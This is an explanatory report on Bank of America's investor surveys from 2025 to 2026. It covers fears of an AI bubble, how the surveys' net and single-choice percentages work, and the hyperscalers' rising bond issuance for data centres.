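# Bank of America's investor surveys and the fear of an AI bubble, 2025–2026

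## How Bank of America surveys investors and what the percentages mean

In February 2026, credit investors surveyed by Bank of America named an "AI bubble" as their top concern for the first time. Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026) reports that 23% of those who buy highly rated corporate debt named it, up from 9% in December. A week earlier, a record share of respondents to the bank's monthly fund manager survey had said that companies were investing too much.

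The two results come from separate surveys with different questions, different respondents and different kinds of percentage. An AI bubble broadly means that investment in AI and the prices of AI companies are higher than later earnings will justify. The bank gives respondents the label "AI bubble" without defining it, so one may be thinking of share prices and another of the money going into data centres. In charts of past answers, its strategists also write "AI equity bubble" and "AI stock bubble".

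### Two polls of the bank's clients

The better known of the two is the Global Fund Manager Survey, which the strategist Michael Hartnett runs every month. Its respondents manage pension money, mutual funds and hedge funds, and they answer questions on topics including economic growth, inflation, interest rates, currencies, how much cash they hold, which shares they favour and what they fear. Hartnett and Shelekhin (2026) wrote up the May 2026 edition with two colleagues in *In It to Win It*, which has more than fifty charts. Clients answered between 8 and 14 May, and the bank published the results five days later, on 19 May.

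The credit investor survey is smaller and comes out every few months. Its respondents buy corporate debt, and Barnaby Martin is among the strategists who report the results. The February 2026 edition had 54 respondents, including insurance companies, pension funds and hedge funds, according to *'AI bubble' becomes credit's biggest scare*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's report on the Bloomberg story.

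Those 54 clients worked in two markets, investment grade and high yield. Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies judge unlikely to default. Debt rated below that is called high yield because the borrower has to pay more interest to find a lender. The bank has long reported the two groups' answers separately. In an older edition, for instance, 31% of investment-grade and 25% of high-yield investors believed that more bond-buying by the European Central Bank would lift asset prices, according to Next Finance's *Credit Investor Survey*. So the 23% in the February headline is a share of the investment-grade respondents only. News reports do not give the number of investment-grade respondents, but it cannot exceed 54, so at most about 12 people (23% of 54) ranked the AI bubble first.

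The NZ Herald covered an earlier edition of the survey, from when the bank still used the Merrill Lynch name for this research. The respondents were European money managers. Almost 30% of them named a global recession as their largest concern, and 2% named Brexit. Bloomberg described the February 2026 respondents only as clients of the bank.

Credit investors watch the credit spread, which shareholders can mostly ignore. It is the extra yield that a corporate bond pays over a government bond of similar maturity. If a ten-year US Treasury bond yields 4.5% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.3%, the spread is 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points. Lenders demand a wider spread when they grow nervous about a company. When spreads are narrow, or "tight", lenders receive little extra yield for the risk of default. The total yield can still be high if government bonds themselves pay well,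 and BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026) uses this to explain why investors bought record amounts of investment-grade debt at spreads close to their narrowest since Covid. If AI earns far more than anyone expects, a bondholder who waits until maturity still collects only the agreed interest and the principal, while a shareholder's gain has no fixed limit.

Bank of America does not release either survey to the general public. Clients can read the bank's research, and participants in the fund manager survey receive the full results only for the months in which they answered. Everyone else relies on wire reports, newsletters and occasional reposts of the whole report. The report has fifty-odd charts, but a news story usually includes only five or ten figures. Even less of the credit survey reaches the public.

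### How many people answer, and who they are

News reports often give different sizes for the same fund manager survey. For February 2026, Mace News' *BofA Global Research Fund Manager Survey* (2026) lists 190 panellists with $512 billion under management. Masoni's Reuters story from the same day, *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting*, lists 162 managers overseeing $440 billion.

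Both totals are correct. The larger one includes panellists who answer only questions about their own region, such as Asia or Europe. The smaller one counts only the people who answered the global questions, which include those about tail risks, credit events and overinvestment. In May 2026, 170 of the 200 panellists answered the global questions and 92 answered the regional ones. These groups overlap because 62 regional specialists answered both sets, according to a table at the back of the survey. Lam, Akutsu and colleagues (2026), who wrote the Asian edition for that month, give the same three counts.

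| Survey | All panellists | Answered global questions | Answered regional questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 430 ($1.3 trillion) | 380 ($1.2 trillion) | 221 ($552 billion) |
| February 2026 | 190 ($512 billion) | 162 ($440 billion) | not in news reports |
| May 2026 | 200 ($517 billion) | 170 ($461 billion) | 92 ($209 billion) |

The AI bubble readings of 2026 come from panels of 160 to 180 people, less than half the size of the October 2021 panel, which Wu and Jung (2021) describe as a record. *Award Winning Global Research*, on Bank of America's website, still puts the survey at about 400 managers. That may be the number the bank approaches, or a figure from the years with larger panels.

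Of the 170 respondents in May, 75 were portfolio managers, 53 were asset allocators, strategists or economists, 30 were chief investment officers and 12 held other posts. Eighty came from mutual funds and similar vehicles, 43 from pension funds, insurers and other institutions, and only 13 from hedge funds and trading desks. Because 31 of the 170 did not directly control any money, the term "fund manager" doesn't quite fit everyone in the group.

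The published totals for the assets respondents manage are estimates, because respondents choose a bracket, from "up to $250 million" to "around $10 billion or more". Multiplying the number of people in each bracket by the amount in its label, with everyone in the top bracket counted as managing exactly $10 billion, gives the published total of $461 billion for May. The same calculation matches the published totals for March and April to the nearest billion. The total will be too low if anyone in the top bracket manages much more than $10 billion.

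On this arithmetic, the 27 people in the top bracket manage $270 billion, almost 60% of the money, but give only 16% of the answers. Hartnett and his colleagues report results as percentages of investors and mention no weighting by assets. A manager with $200 million therefore counts as much as one with $20 billion, and a sentence such as "investors with $440 billion fear a bubble" would misdescribe the result. Unless a source states otherwise, percentages from these surveys are best read as shares of respondents.

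The respondents are clients who volunteer by contacting Hartnett or their sales representative at the bank, and they can skip a month. They are not a random sample of the world's investors, so the usual margin of error does not strictly apply, but it gives a sense of scale. If 25% of a random sample of 162 people chose an answer, the margin would be about seven percentage points either way. Self-selection adds further error that no formula measures.

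The respondents also change from month to month. April and May 2026 both had 170 respondents to the global questions, but the number of chief investment officers rose from 27 to 30 and the number of people in the top asset bracket fell from 30 to 27. When a percentage moves by a few points between two surveys, the cause may be respondents changing their minds, different people responding, or both. The published tables do not show how much each contributed.

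### Questions that ask for one answer from a list

The question behind most headlines about the AI bubble is "What do you consider the biggest 'tail risk'?" A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. Each respondent picks one. In May 2026, respondents chose a second wave of inflation (40%), geopolitical conflict (20%), a disorderly rise in bond yields (18%), an AI bubble (11%), private credit (6%), and the US midterm elections and a trade war (1% each).

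Each investor can choose only one answer, so a rise in one answer's share lowers the combined share of the others. When the share choosing inflation rose 14 points in a month that May, the other answers together lost 14. A falling share for the AI bubble can therefore mean that investors are less worried about AI, or that they are just as worried as before but now fear something else more.

The ranking can mislead in the other direction, because an answer can rise to first place while its share falls. In January 2026, according to Mace News, 28% of fund managers named geopolitical conflict and 27% named an AI bubble. In February the AI bubble ranked first with 25%, a decrease equivalent to about three people, because geopolitical conflict had dropped out of the top three answers.

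The list of tail risks changes between surveys. According to gmt8press' *Bank of America survey showed that concerns about an AI bubble have*, private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, first appeared as a tail risk in December 2025 and drew 14%. That month, the share choosing the AI bubble fell from 45% to 38%. Some investors may have switched to the new answer, perhaps because they had been worried all along about who was lending to data centres. This is a guess, since the bank publishes totals and not how individual investors changed their answers.

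A second question has the same form: "What is the most likely source of a systemic credit event?" A systemic credit event is a failure or loss in debt markets that spreads through the financial system, as losses on American mortgages did in 2008. The question asks only where such an event would start, so respondents who think one very unlikely still have to pick a source. In May 2026, 42% chose US shadow banking, which the bank's chart equates with private credit, and 34% chose "AI hyperscaler capex".

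Capex is short for capital expenditure, which is spending on things a company will use for years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Hyperscalers are the largest operators of data centres. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026) counts five: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Others leave out Oracle, which is one reason totals for hyperscaler spending differ. Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026) put the 2026 capex plans of the four biggest US technology companies at about $650 billion. IESE Business School (2026) found that forecasts of hyperscaler capex for 2026 had risen from $296 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $690 billion.

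Spending on that scale can lead a company to borrow. A company's free cash flow is the cash its operations bring in minus its capex. When capex grows faster than operating cash, as IESE found at several of these companies, free cash flow shrinks. Once it turns negative, the company has to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow.

The answer choices here may also change between surveys. May's list included Japanese government debt, which 4% chose. *美银基金经理调查*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists "government debt" in second place for September, with 25%. If the bank widened the option from Japan to all countries, the two figures measure different things.

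In the main question of the credit investor survey, respondents also choose one top concern, but from a different list. Besides an AI bubble, the February 2026 answers included a credit bubble, geopolitics, central bank mistakes and the risk that AI makes companies obsolete, which 10% chose. Investors who fear that AI will work well enough to ruin the software firms whose bonds they hold can therefore choose that answer instead of an AI bubble. That month, 25% of fund managers and 23% of credit investors named an AI bubble, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups had different alternatives.

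Fund managers also say whether they would most like companies to use their cash flow to increase capital spending, improve balance sheets (mostly by paying down debt) or return cash to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. In May 2026, 25% chose capital spending, 34% balance sheets and 28% returning cash to shareholders. The answers apply to companies in general, so a respondent who wants less debt at an airline and more data centres at Microsoft cannot express both. News stories nevertheless tend to present the results as advice from chief investment officers to chief executives.

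Bank of America also asks investors directly, "Do you think that AI stocks are in a bubble?" In May 2026, 40% answered yes and 50% no, but only 11% of the same panel named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk. With 170 respondents, those shares come to about 68 and 19 people, so at least 49 investors believed that AI stocks were in a bubble but considered something else the biggest tail risk. A reader who saw only the 11% would wrongly conclude that the belief in a bubble had nearly died out. Readers could also confuse two different measures in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk in November* (2026) points out that the survey that month had separate questions on the top tail risk and on possible sources of market disruption, and that AI led on both.

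### Net percentages

Whether companies are investing too much is a question with opposite answers, and the bank reports it as a net percentage: the share giving one answer minus the share giving the opposite one. Suppose that 45% of respondents say companies are overinvesting, 10% say they are underinvesting and 45% say investment is about right. The result is

45% − 10% = net 35% overinvesting.

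The net figure leaves out the middle group, though it is as large as the group that worries. Very different sets of answers can also produce the same figure. If 35% of investors said "overinvesting", nobody said "underinvesting" and 65% were content, the result would be net 35%. The result would be the same if 60% said "overinvesting" and 25% said "underinvesting", although investors would be far more divided.

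The example uses 35 because a net 35% was the record reading in February 2026. *February 2026 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey* (atranicapital, 2026) correctly gives it as a net figure, but Bloomberg wrote that "about 35%" of investors had warned of overinvestment. A net 35% means that at least 35% of respondents said so, but the true share could be as high as 67.5% if everyone else gave the opposite answer (67.5 minus 32.5 is 35). News reports rarely include the underlying shares, and without them readers can't tell whether a third of the panel was worried or two thirds.

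Net figures also move faster than the shares of respondents giving each answer. A respondent who goes from "about right" to "overinvesting" adds one to the net count, while one who goes from "underinvesting" to "overinvesting" adds two. In April 2026 a net 14% of investors expected company profits to deteriorate, and in May a net 17% expected them to improve. That 31-point swing could result from fewer than one in six investors reversing their answer.

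The bank uses the same subtraction for what investors own. A fund manager is overweight in an asset when they hold more of it than their benchmark, the index against which clients judge them, and underweight when they hold less. In May 2026 a net 33% were overweight technology shares. The figure measures how common overweight positions are but not how large, because a manager slightly above the benchmark counts the same as one far above it.

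One advantage of a net percentage over the tail-risk question for tracking the fear of a bubble is that it doesn't have to fall when investors start to worry about a war or inflation. They can still think companies are overspending. For the same reason, a net 35% on overinvestment and a 25% share for the AI bubble don't show that overinvestment is the larger worry.

### The bank's stake in the subject

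On the front page of its May survey, Bank of America discloses that its securities arm does and seeks to do business with companies its research covers, and that this creates a possible "conflict of interest that could affect the objectivity" of the report. Later in the report, the bank says that its research staff's pay depends partly on the profits of the whole corporation, including investment banking.

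The wording is standard and is no sign that anyone has tampered with the answers. It appears word for word in Bank of America's *10 Micro Themes for 2026* (2026), a research report unrelated to the survey. The percentages are the clients' own answers, but the bank's strategists write the questions, choose which risks to list and what to call them, and decide which of fifty charts to put in the opening summary, where reporters look first. They also interpret the results for clients, whose trading earns the bank money. In the May report, they said early June was "ripe for profit-taking" and listed trades for clients who wanted to bet against the crowd.

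## August 2025 to January 2026: fund managers begin to fear an AI bubble

In Bank of America's August 2025 survey, conducted from 31 July to 7 August, 14% of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, which placed it fourth. According to interactive investor's *Fund managers stay bullish despite tariff and AI fears* (2025), the top three were a trade war that causes a global recession (29%), inflation that keeps the US Federal Reserve from cutting interest rates (27%) and a disorderly rise in bond yields (20%). By November the AI bubble ranked first with 45%, but by January 2026 it had fallen to second with 27%.

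| Survey | AI bubble as biggest tail risk | Rank | Highest other answer | Are AI stocks in a bubble? | Cash, share of assets | Net overweight equities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 14% | 4th | trade war, 29% | 41% yes, 52% no | 3.9% | 14% |
| September 2025 | 11% | 4th or lower | inflation, 26% | 41% yes, 48% no | – | 28% |
| October 2025 | 33% | 1st | inflation, 27% | 54% yes, 38% no | 3.8% | – |
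| November 2025 | 45% | 1st | – | 53% yes | 3.7% | 34% |
| December 2025 | 38% | 1st | bond yields, 19% | – | 3.3% | 42% |
| January 2026 | 27% | 2nd | geopolitical conflict, 28% | 55% no | 3.2% | 48% |

A dash marks a figure that news reports leave out.

### From fourth place to first

For much of 2025, respondents mostly named a trade war as the biggest tail risk. A record 80% chose it in April (Baxter, 2025, *AI fears fail to dent fund manager optimism*). That share shrank as the United States reached agreements with Japan, the European Union and others, but an AI bubble did not replace it at first. In September, 26% chose inflation and 24% chose the Federal Reserve losing its independence and the dollar weakening as a result (Jackson, 2025, *Fund managers pile into tech stocks despite record overvaluation fears*). The share choosing an AI bubble slipped to 11%, or about 18 of 165 people,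 although a record 58% of respondents thought global shares were overvalued.

In October an AI bubble led the list for the first time, chosen by 33% of respondents, up from 11% in September. The survey ran from 3 to 9 October and had 166 respondents, so about 55 people chose that answer. The 22-point gain came partly from the Federal Reserve answer, which lost 10 points, and the trade war, which lost 7. Inflation gained a point and stayed close behind.

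The share of respondents who said AI stocks were in a bubble also rose, from 41% to 54%, so more of them did believe in one. The jump alone would not have shown this, because respondents could choose only one risk, and more could have chosen a bubble simply because other fears had faded.

Bank of America does not ask fund managers why they fear a bubble, but the timing suggests that a series of deals between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its suppliers, including the chip companies Nvidia and AMD, contributed. According to Quartz, the deals pushed technology shares to records but also reminded investors of vendor financing, a practice from the dot-com years. A supplier gives financial support to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. This raises sales, but the supplier is funding some of the demand itself, and if the customer fails, it can lose both the sales and the money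 it provided.

Prominent people in the industry were also talking of a bubble. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in August that investors were overexcited about AI, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, spoke in early October of an "industrial bubble", according to The Daily Upside's *Bubble Fears Surface as Bull Market Turns Three*. Altman's remark can't have done much by itself to raise fund managers' fears, since the share of them citing an AI bubble fell in the next survey.

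Only 5% of respondents chose a trade war in October, but they answered just before tensions between the United States and China flared up again, as Barnes (2025) notes in *Investor Demand*. A poll taken a week later might have given the AI bubble a smaller lead.

### November 2025: "overinvesting" for the first time in twenty years

The November survey ran from 7 to 13 November and had 202 panellists with $550 billion under management, of whom 172 answered the global questions. A net 20% said companies were overinvesting, a view the panel had not held since August 2005, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *For the first time in 20 years*. The bank attributed the jump to the "magnitude and financing" of the AI capex boom.

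In November, fund managers who thought companies spent too much outnumbered those who thought they spent too little for the first time in two decades. The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2025) calls the first group a majority, but a net 20% means its share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The question is about companies in general, so the link to AI is the bank's interpretation, though a plausible one. The bank's charts that month included one on Meta and Microsoft, which were spending almost 40% of their annual sales on capex, according to Off the Charts' *Moving with the Crowds* (2025). "Financing" refers to the hyperscalers' growing use of debt.

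The share naming an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk rose from 33% in October to 45% (about 77 people) in November, while the share who thought AI stocks were in a bubble slipped by a point, to 53%. The rise therefore probably came mostly from people who already suspected a bubble in October and now ranked it higher among the risks. The financial press had been covering the subject for weeks, and investingLive's *BofA FMS* (2025) remarked that, given this coverage, the findings should surprise nobody.

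Respondents also saw AI as a source of both gains and risks for 2026. Jones (2025) reports in *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets* that 43% chose widespread productivity gains from AI as the most bullish development. For the most bearish, 45% chose inflation followed by interest-rate rises, and 26% chose a stall in AI capex. The panel, on balance, thought this spending excessive, but a halt would still hurt the shares of chip makers, builders and power-equipment firms, which earn revenue from it.

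### Why worried managers stayed invested

Fund managers bought more shares even as the fear grew. Cash fell to 3.7% of assets in November and to a record low of 3.2% in January. The net percentage of managers overweight equities rose from 14% in August to 48% in January, against a long-run average of 25%. Bank of America treats cash below 4% as a signal to sell shares, because fully invested managers have little money left to buy more.

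The contradiction may arise partly because the survey totals combine different people's answers. In November, a net 34% of managers were overweight equities, and 53% said AI stocks were in a bubble. These figures add up to only 87%, so both could be true even if no manager belonged to both groups. Some managers surely did, but the published totals don't show how many.

Managers can also own shares without owning many AI stocks. In November their largest overweights were in healthcare, emerging markets and banks, and a net 6% were underweight US shares. That explanation weakened in December. Atrani Capital's *December 2025 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey* (2025) shows that a net 6% were then overweight US shares. A net 21% were overweight technology, the highest since July 2024.

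Then there is the wording. A tail risk is unlikely by definition, so naming one is no forecast. Suppose a manager sees a 10% chance that shares fall by 40% and a 90% chance that they gain 12%. The expected return is

0.9 × 12% − 0.1 × 40% = 6.8%,

which is well above the roughly 4% that cash earned in late 2025. This manager could sincerely call an AI bubble the biggest danger and still hold shares.

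The same reasoning works less well for the respondents who thought AI stocks were already in a bubble. Their difficulty is timing, because a bubble can keep growing for years and clients judge a manager against an index that grows with it. In the October edition of the bank's European survey, 36% of respondents worried about missing a rally by leaving equities too early or selling too much. Barnes' report on that survey is the most direct evidence for this explanation, though the survey's panel is regional.

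Many managers also had positive reasons to hold shares. In November, 53% believed that AI was already raising productivity. By December a net 18% expected stronger global growth, after a record net 82% had expected weaker growth in April. Still, Hartnett said in October that concerns about AI and private credit were keeping investors from being fully bullish, according to LongPort.

Others doubted that companies were overbuilding. Brian Colello, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, argued in the Khaleej Times that AI chips are so expensive, and go out of date so quickly, that companies are unlikely to buy more than they need. In the dot-com years, by contrast, telecom firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone wanted.

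Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If chips last five years, their owners have five years to earn back the cost. Krishna estimated that $8 trillion of capex would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to cover interest, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Bank of America predicts an 'air pocket,' not an AI bubble*. That assumes an interest rate of 10%, about double what highly rated companies were paying. But if all $8 trillion went on equipment that wore out or became obsolete in five years, replacing it would cost $1.6 trillion a year, twice Krishna's figure for interest. Colello's point helps only if companies can judge their future needs well, which is in dispute.

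### The bank's own forecast: an "air pocket"

Bank of America's analysts were less worried than the clients they polled. BofA Global Research's *10 Key Macro Views Shaping 2026* (2025), published in early December, listed "No AI bubble yet" as its second view. Savita Subramanian, the bank's head of US equity strategy, expected an "air pocket" instead, a period when capital spending runs ahead of the revenue it brings in and AI shares fall without crashing.

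Subramanian's case rested on a comparison with 2000. As in 2000, a few companies dominated the market, and on 9 of the 20 valuation measures the team follows, the S&P 500 index of large US companies was more expensive than during the dot-com bubble. But this time Wall Street strategists recommended putting a much smaller part of a portfolio into shares, profits were growing, stock-market flotations were smaller and there was less speculation in unprofitable companies. The hyperscalers' capex was also lower, relative to their size, than that of telecom companies in 1999 and 2000.

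The air pocket came from uncertainty about how much AI would earn and from a shortage of electricity. A data centre waiting for power earns nothing, even though most of its cost has already been paid. Subramanian warned that the hyperscalers were running out of operating cash to spend. Merrill's *Outlook 2026* (2025), a video from the bank's wealth-management arm, advised buying the companies that receive capex money and being warier of those that spend or borrow it.

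This meant a target of 7,100 for the S&P 500 at the end of 2026, a gain of only 4% to 5%. Subramanian expected earnings per share to grow by 14% but investors to pay 5% to 10% less for each dollar of earnings. If they paid 8% less, for example, the index would rise by about 5% (1.14 × 0.92 ≈ 1.05). Investing.com's *Bank of America turns cautious on U.S. stocks, sees 'modest returns'* (2025) gives the bank's range as a wide 5,500 to 8,500.

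Some of the bank's other teams were more worried. Its economists thought the AI boom would probably end like the 1990s boom, with a few winners and many losers, and that this could disrupt credit markets, though not before 2027. Hartnett recommended betting against the hyperscalers' bonds in the same report in which colleagues saw no bubble in AI shares.

An air pocket and a bubble can look the same at first, because in both cases spending grows faster than revenue and prices fall. They differ in whether the revenue eventually arrives, so a drop in AI shares during 2026 would not have shown whether Subramanian or the worried fund managers were right.

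Jean Boivin of the BlackRock Investment Institute, the research arm of the world's largest asset manager, found the widespread talk of a bubble reassuring. He argued that it showed people were aware of the risk, and that silence would be more alarming. Rogelberg cites Meta as an example of such scepticism, since its shares fell 9% in October after the company raised its capital spending plans. But awareness protects investors only if they act on it, and the fund managers' cash levels suggest that few did.

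### December and January: the fear recedes

In the next survey, held from 5 to 11 December, fund managers still chose the AI bubble most often, but the share who did so had dropped to 38%. *Pro investors pump cash into stocks and commodities at record rate* (Evans, 2025) gives the figure as 37%. The addition of private credit to the list of answers can't fully explain the drop, because the net share who said companies were overinvesting also fell, from 20% to 14%, and private credit wasn't an option on that question. Asked where a systemic credit event would most likely start, 40% chose private equity and private credit, and 29% chose AI hyperscaler capex.

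In January 2026 geopolitical conflict overtook the AI bubble, 28% to 27%, a lead of about two people among the 196 who answered the global questions. Geopolitics had last ranked first in October 2024 (Preston, 2026, *Bulls march on in the new year*). The poll closed on 15 January, before President Trump threatened European allies with tariffs over Greenland, so that dispute can't account for the result.

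By January the fear of an AI bubble had declined, as well as falling to second place behind geopolitics. That month 55% of respondents said that AI stocks were not in a bubble, up from 38% in October. Nearly half had no protection against a sharp fall in share prices, the most since 2018, according to Deep News' *Moment of Extreme Greed! Bank of America Fund Manager Survey*. Hartnett warned that low hedging does no harm while surprises are good but matters a great deal when they are bad.

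The share of fund managers fearing an AI bubble peaked for the autumn and winter at 45% in November. It had fallen in three consecutive surveys by February, when the credit survey's figure rose from 9% to 23%. The fund managers' share reached 45% again in July 2026, according to Webull's *Optimism on the Economy Is at a Record*.

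## How borrowing for data centres exposed bondholders to the AI boom

While fund managers' fear of an AI bubble eased over the winter, the companies building AI data centres became some of the largest borrowers in the corporate bond market. Until then, bond investors could mostly ignore the boom because the hyperscalers paid for it out of their own profits. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the hyperscalers sold about $190 billion of bonds, and many investors who only wanted a broad portfolio of corporate debt ended up lending to them.

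### From operating cash to bonds

The hyperscalers long carried much less debt than other American companies, as Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) show in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Their businesses brought in more cash than they could spend on buildings and machines. Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026) puts the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $262.5 billion in 2020 and $602.8 billion in 2025.

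From mid-2023 to early 2026, the five companies' capex grew by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%, according to the research group Epoch AI (2026). At those rates, a company with $100 billion in operating cash flow and $60 billion in capex would have $40 billion left over in the first year and $21 billion in the second, but would be $22 billion short in the third.

The five had reached very different points on this path by early 2026.

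| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Microsoft together | about $324 billion | $174.6 billion | 54% |
| Meta | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | 62% |
| Amazon | $139.5 billion | $131.8 billion | 94% |
| Oracle (year to February 2026) | $23.5 billion | about $48 billion | 205% |

The figures are for calendar 2025, except Oracle's. Amazon's and Meta's come from their own results (Amazon 2026; Meta 2026). Oracle's operating cash flow comes from Oracle (2026), and its capex is calculated from that figure and the free cash flow of minus $24.7 billion reported in Fortune (2026). Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* puts capex at $91.5 billion for Alphabet and $83.1 billion for Microsoft. Their combined operating cash flow is Calcbench's total minus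 the operating cash flow of the other three companies.

Microsoft was the only one of the five that sold no bonds in the autumn of 2025. Bank of America thought it had "the least need for funding relative to their capex spending", according to Investing.com's *Hyperscaler bond spreads widen as tech giants issue $121bn in debt* (2025). This is partly because Microsoft relies more than the others on finance leases (FactSet, 2026), which spread the cost of equipment over several years. Its cash capex therefore understates what it has committed to spend.

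Oracle had no comparable cushion. Its capex was $21.2 billion in the fiscal year to May 2025, and it expected to spend $50 billion the next year, more than twice the cash its operations generated, so it needed outside funding. On 1 February 2026 Oracle announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year through debt and new shares, to build capacity that OpenAI, Meta, xAI and other customers had already contracted for.

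Meta raised $29.9 billion from new debt in 2025 even though it had $43.6 billion of free cash flow. It spent about $68 billion, or $25 billion more than that cash flow, on share buybacks ($26.2 billion), dividends ($5.3 billion), taxes connected with employees' share awards ($18.4 billion) and stakes in private companies ($18.3 billion). It stopped buying back shares in the last quarter. For 2026 it planned capex of $115 billion to $135 billion, which could exceed everything its operations earned in 2025. Susan Li, the finance chief, still expected the company's own cash to cover this, but said that outside financing might eventually leave Meta owing more than it held in cash (Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026)).

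Amazon had $11.2 billion of free cash flow in 2025 and planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. Its operating cash flow would have to grow by 43% in one year to pay for that spending.

Even a company with enough cash may prefer to borrow. Bank of America's analysts thought the hyperscalers sold bonds to stay financially flexible and lower their cost of capital, as Ma (2025) reports in *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’*. A long bond also spreads the cost of a data centre over the years the centre earns money. Selling new shares gives away part of all future profits, while the interest on a bond is fixed, so executives who expect AI to be very profitable have good reason to choose debt. FactSet calculates that the five companies' additional debt rose from 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026.

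### Seven months of bond sales

| Month | Borrower | Bonds sold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | $18 billion |
| October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | $17.5 billion |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $15 billion |
| February 2026 | Oracle | $25 billion |
| February 2026 | Alphabet | $31.5 billion, in several currencies |
| March 2026 | Amazon | $37 billion and €14.5 billion, together about $54 billion |

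Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) covers Oracle's February sale, and the Reuters journalist Tracy (2026) lists the other sales. Alphabet's February sale included a 100-year bond.

Amazon had first aimed to sell $25 billion to $30 billion of dollar bonds, according to Treasury & Risk (2026), but sold $37 billion in eleven parts, with maturities from two to fifty years. Together with other companies' sales, this brought dollar corporate bond sales on 10 March to $66 billion, breaking the daily record of $52 billion set in 2013 (MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026)).

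The most commonly cited total for 2025 is $121 billion of US corporate bonds, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Tracy takes both figures from a January report by Bank of America. The bank had already published the $121 billion figure in a note on 17 November 2025, and press reports on that note break it down. Dollar bonds sold since September made up $81 billion, which matches the four autumn sales in the table. *Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt* (Edwards, 2025) explains that another $27 billion paid for Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana. That leaves about $13 billion from earlier in the year.

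A separate company borrowed the $27 billion, so it is not Meta's own debt. Without that deal the total falls to $94 billion, still more than three times the earlier average. Reuters, using data from the financial data company LSEG, counted roughly $108 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle (Murugaboopathy (2026)). Borrowing rose several-fold on any of these counts.

Bank of America's forecasts for 2026 soon proved too low. In November it expected the hyperscalers to issue about $100 billion of bonds. By early March it had raised the forecast to $140 billion, and on 13 March, two days after Amazon finished its sale, it raised it again to $175 billion. The hyperscalers had already issued about $110 billion of this, according to RTTNews' *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026). The three 2026 sales in the table account for all of that $110 billion. The bank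 expected another $30 billion from Meta, $20 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Alphabet.

RTTNews links Amazon's bond sale to its investment in OpenAI, which the bank's earlier forecast had not included. OpenAI is also a customer of Amazon's cloud business, so some of the borrowing may have funded a customer as well as data centres. That would resemble the vendor financing that had worried investors in October.

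About a quarter of the $175 billion was to be in foreign currencies, so it is not directly comparable with the $121 billion. Excluding the foreign-currency bonds from the $175 billion and the Louisiana deal from the 2025 total leaves an increase from $94 billion to about $131 billion, or roughly 40%. Wider definitions give far larger totals. Morgan Stanley expected $400 billion in 2026 from hyperscalers and related infrastructure, according to Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026).

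### What bondholders stand to lose

Because bondholders, unlike shareholders, gain nothing extra if AI succeeds beyond expectations, they think mostly about what could go wrong.

Default would be the most damaging outcome, though it is also the least likely for most of these companies. Defaults have ended earlier building booms, and Gerut (2026), in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing*, cites WorldCom and Global Crossing, which both collapsed after borrowing to lay fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

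Bondholders can also lose money while a company pays every bill on time. If a rating agency downgrades the company, buyers want a wider spread, so the price of its existing bonds falls. The fall can be steep when a company drops out of investment grade, because many funds have rules against holding anything lower. In March 2026, Moody's rated Oracle Baa2, two steps above high yield. According to Bloomberg, Oracle's debt had traded for weeks as if it were already high yield. The bonds recovered in early February, when Oracle said it would raise about half of its funding from shares. New shares protect lenders because shareholders take the first losses. But in July 2026 another agency, S&P, cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating.

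Heavy bond supply is the risk that most separates lenders from shareholders, because it can grow when AI is doing well. Strong demand for computing leads companies to build more data centres and issue more bonds to fund them. To find buyers for a large new issue, a company has to offer a slightly wider spread than its existing bonds pay. The existing bonds then fall in price, so their holders lose money. Alphabet and Meta had to pay 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more on new bonds than on their existing debt, according to an analysis by the asset manager Janus Henderson that Gerut cites.

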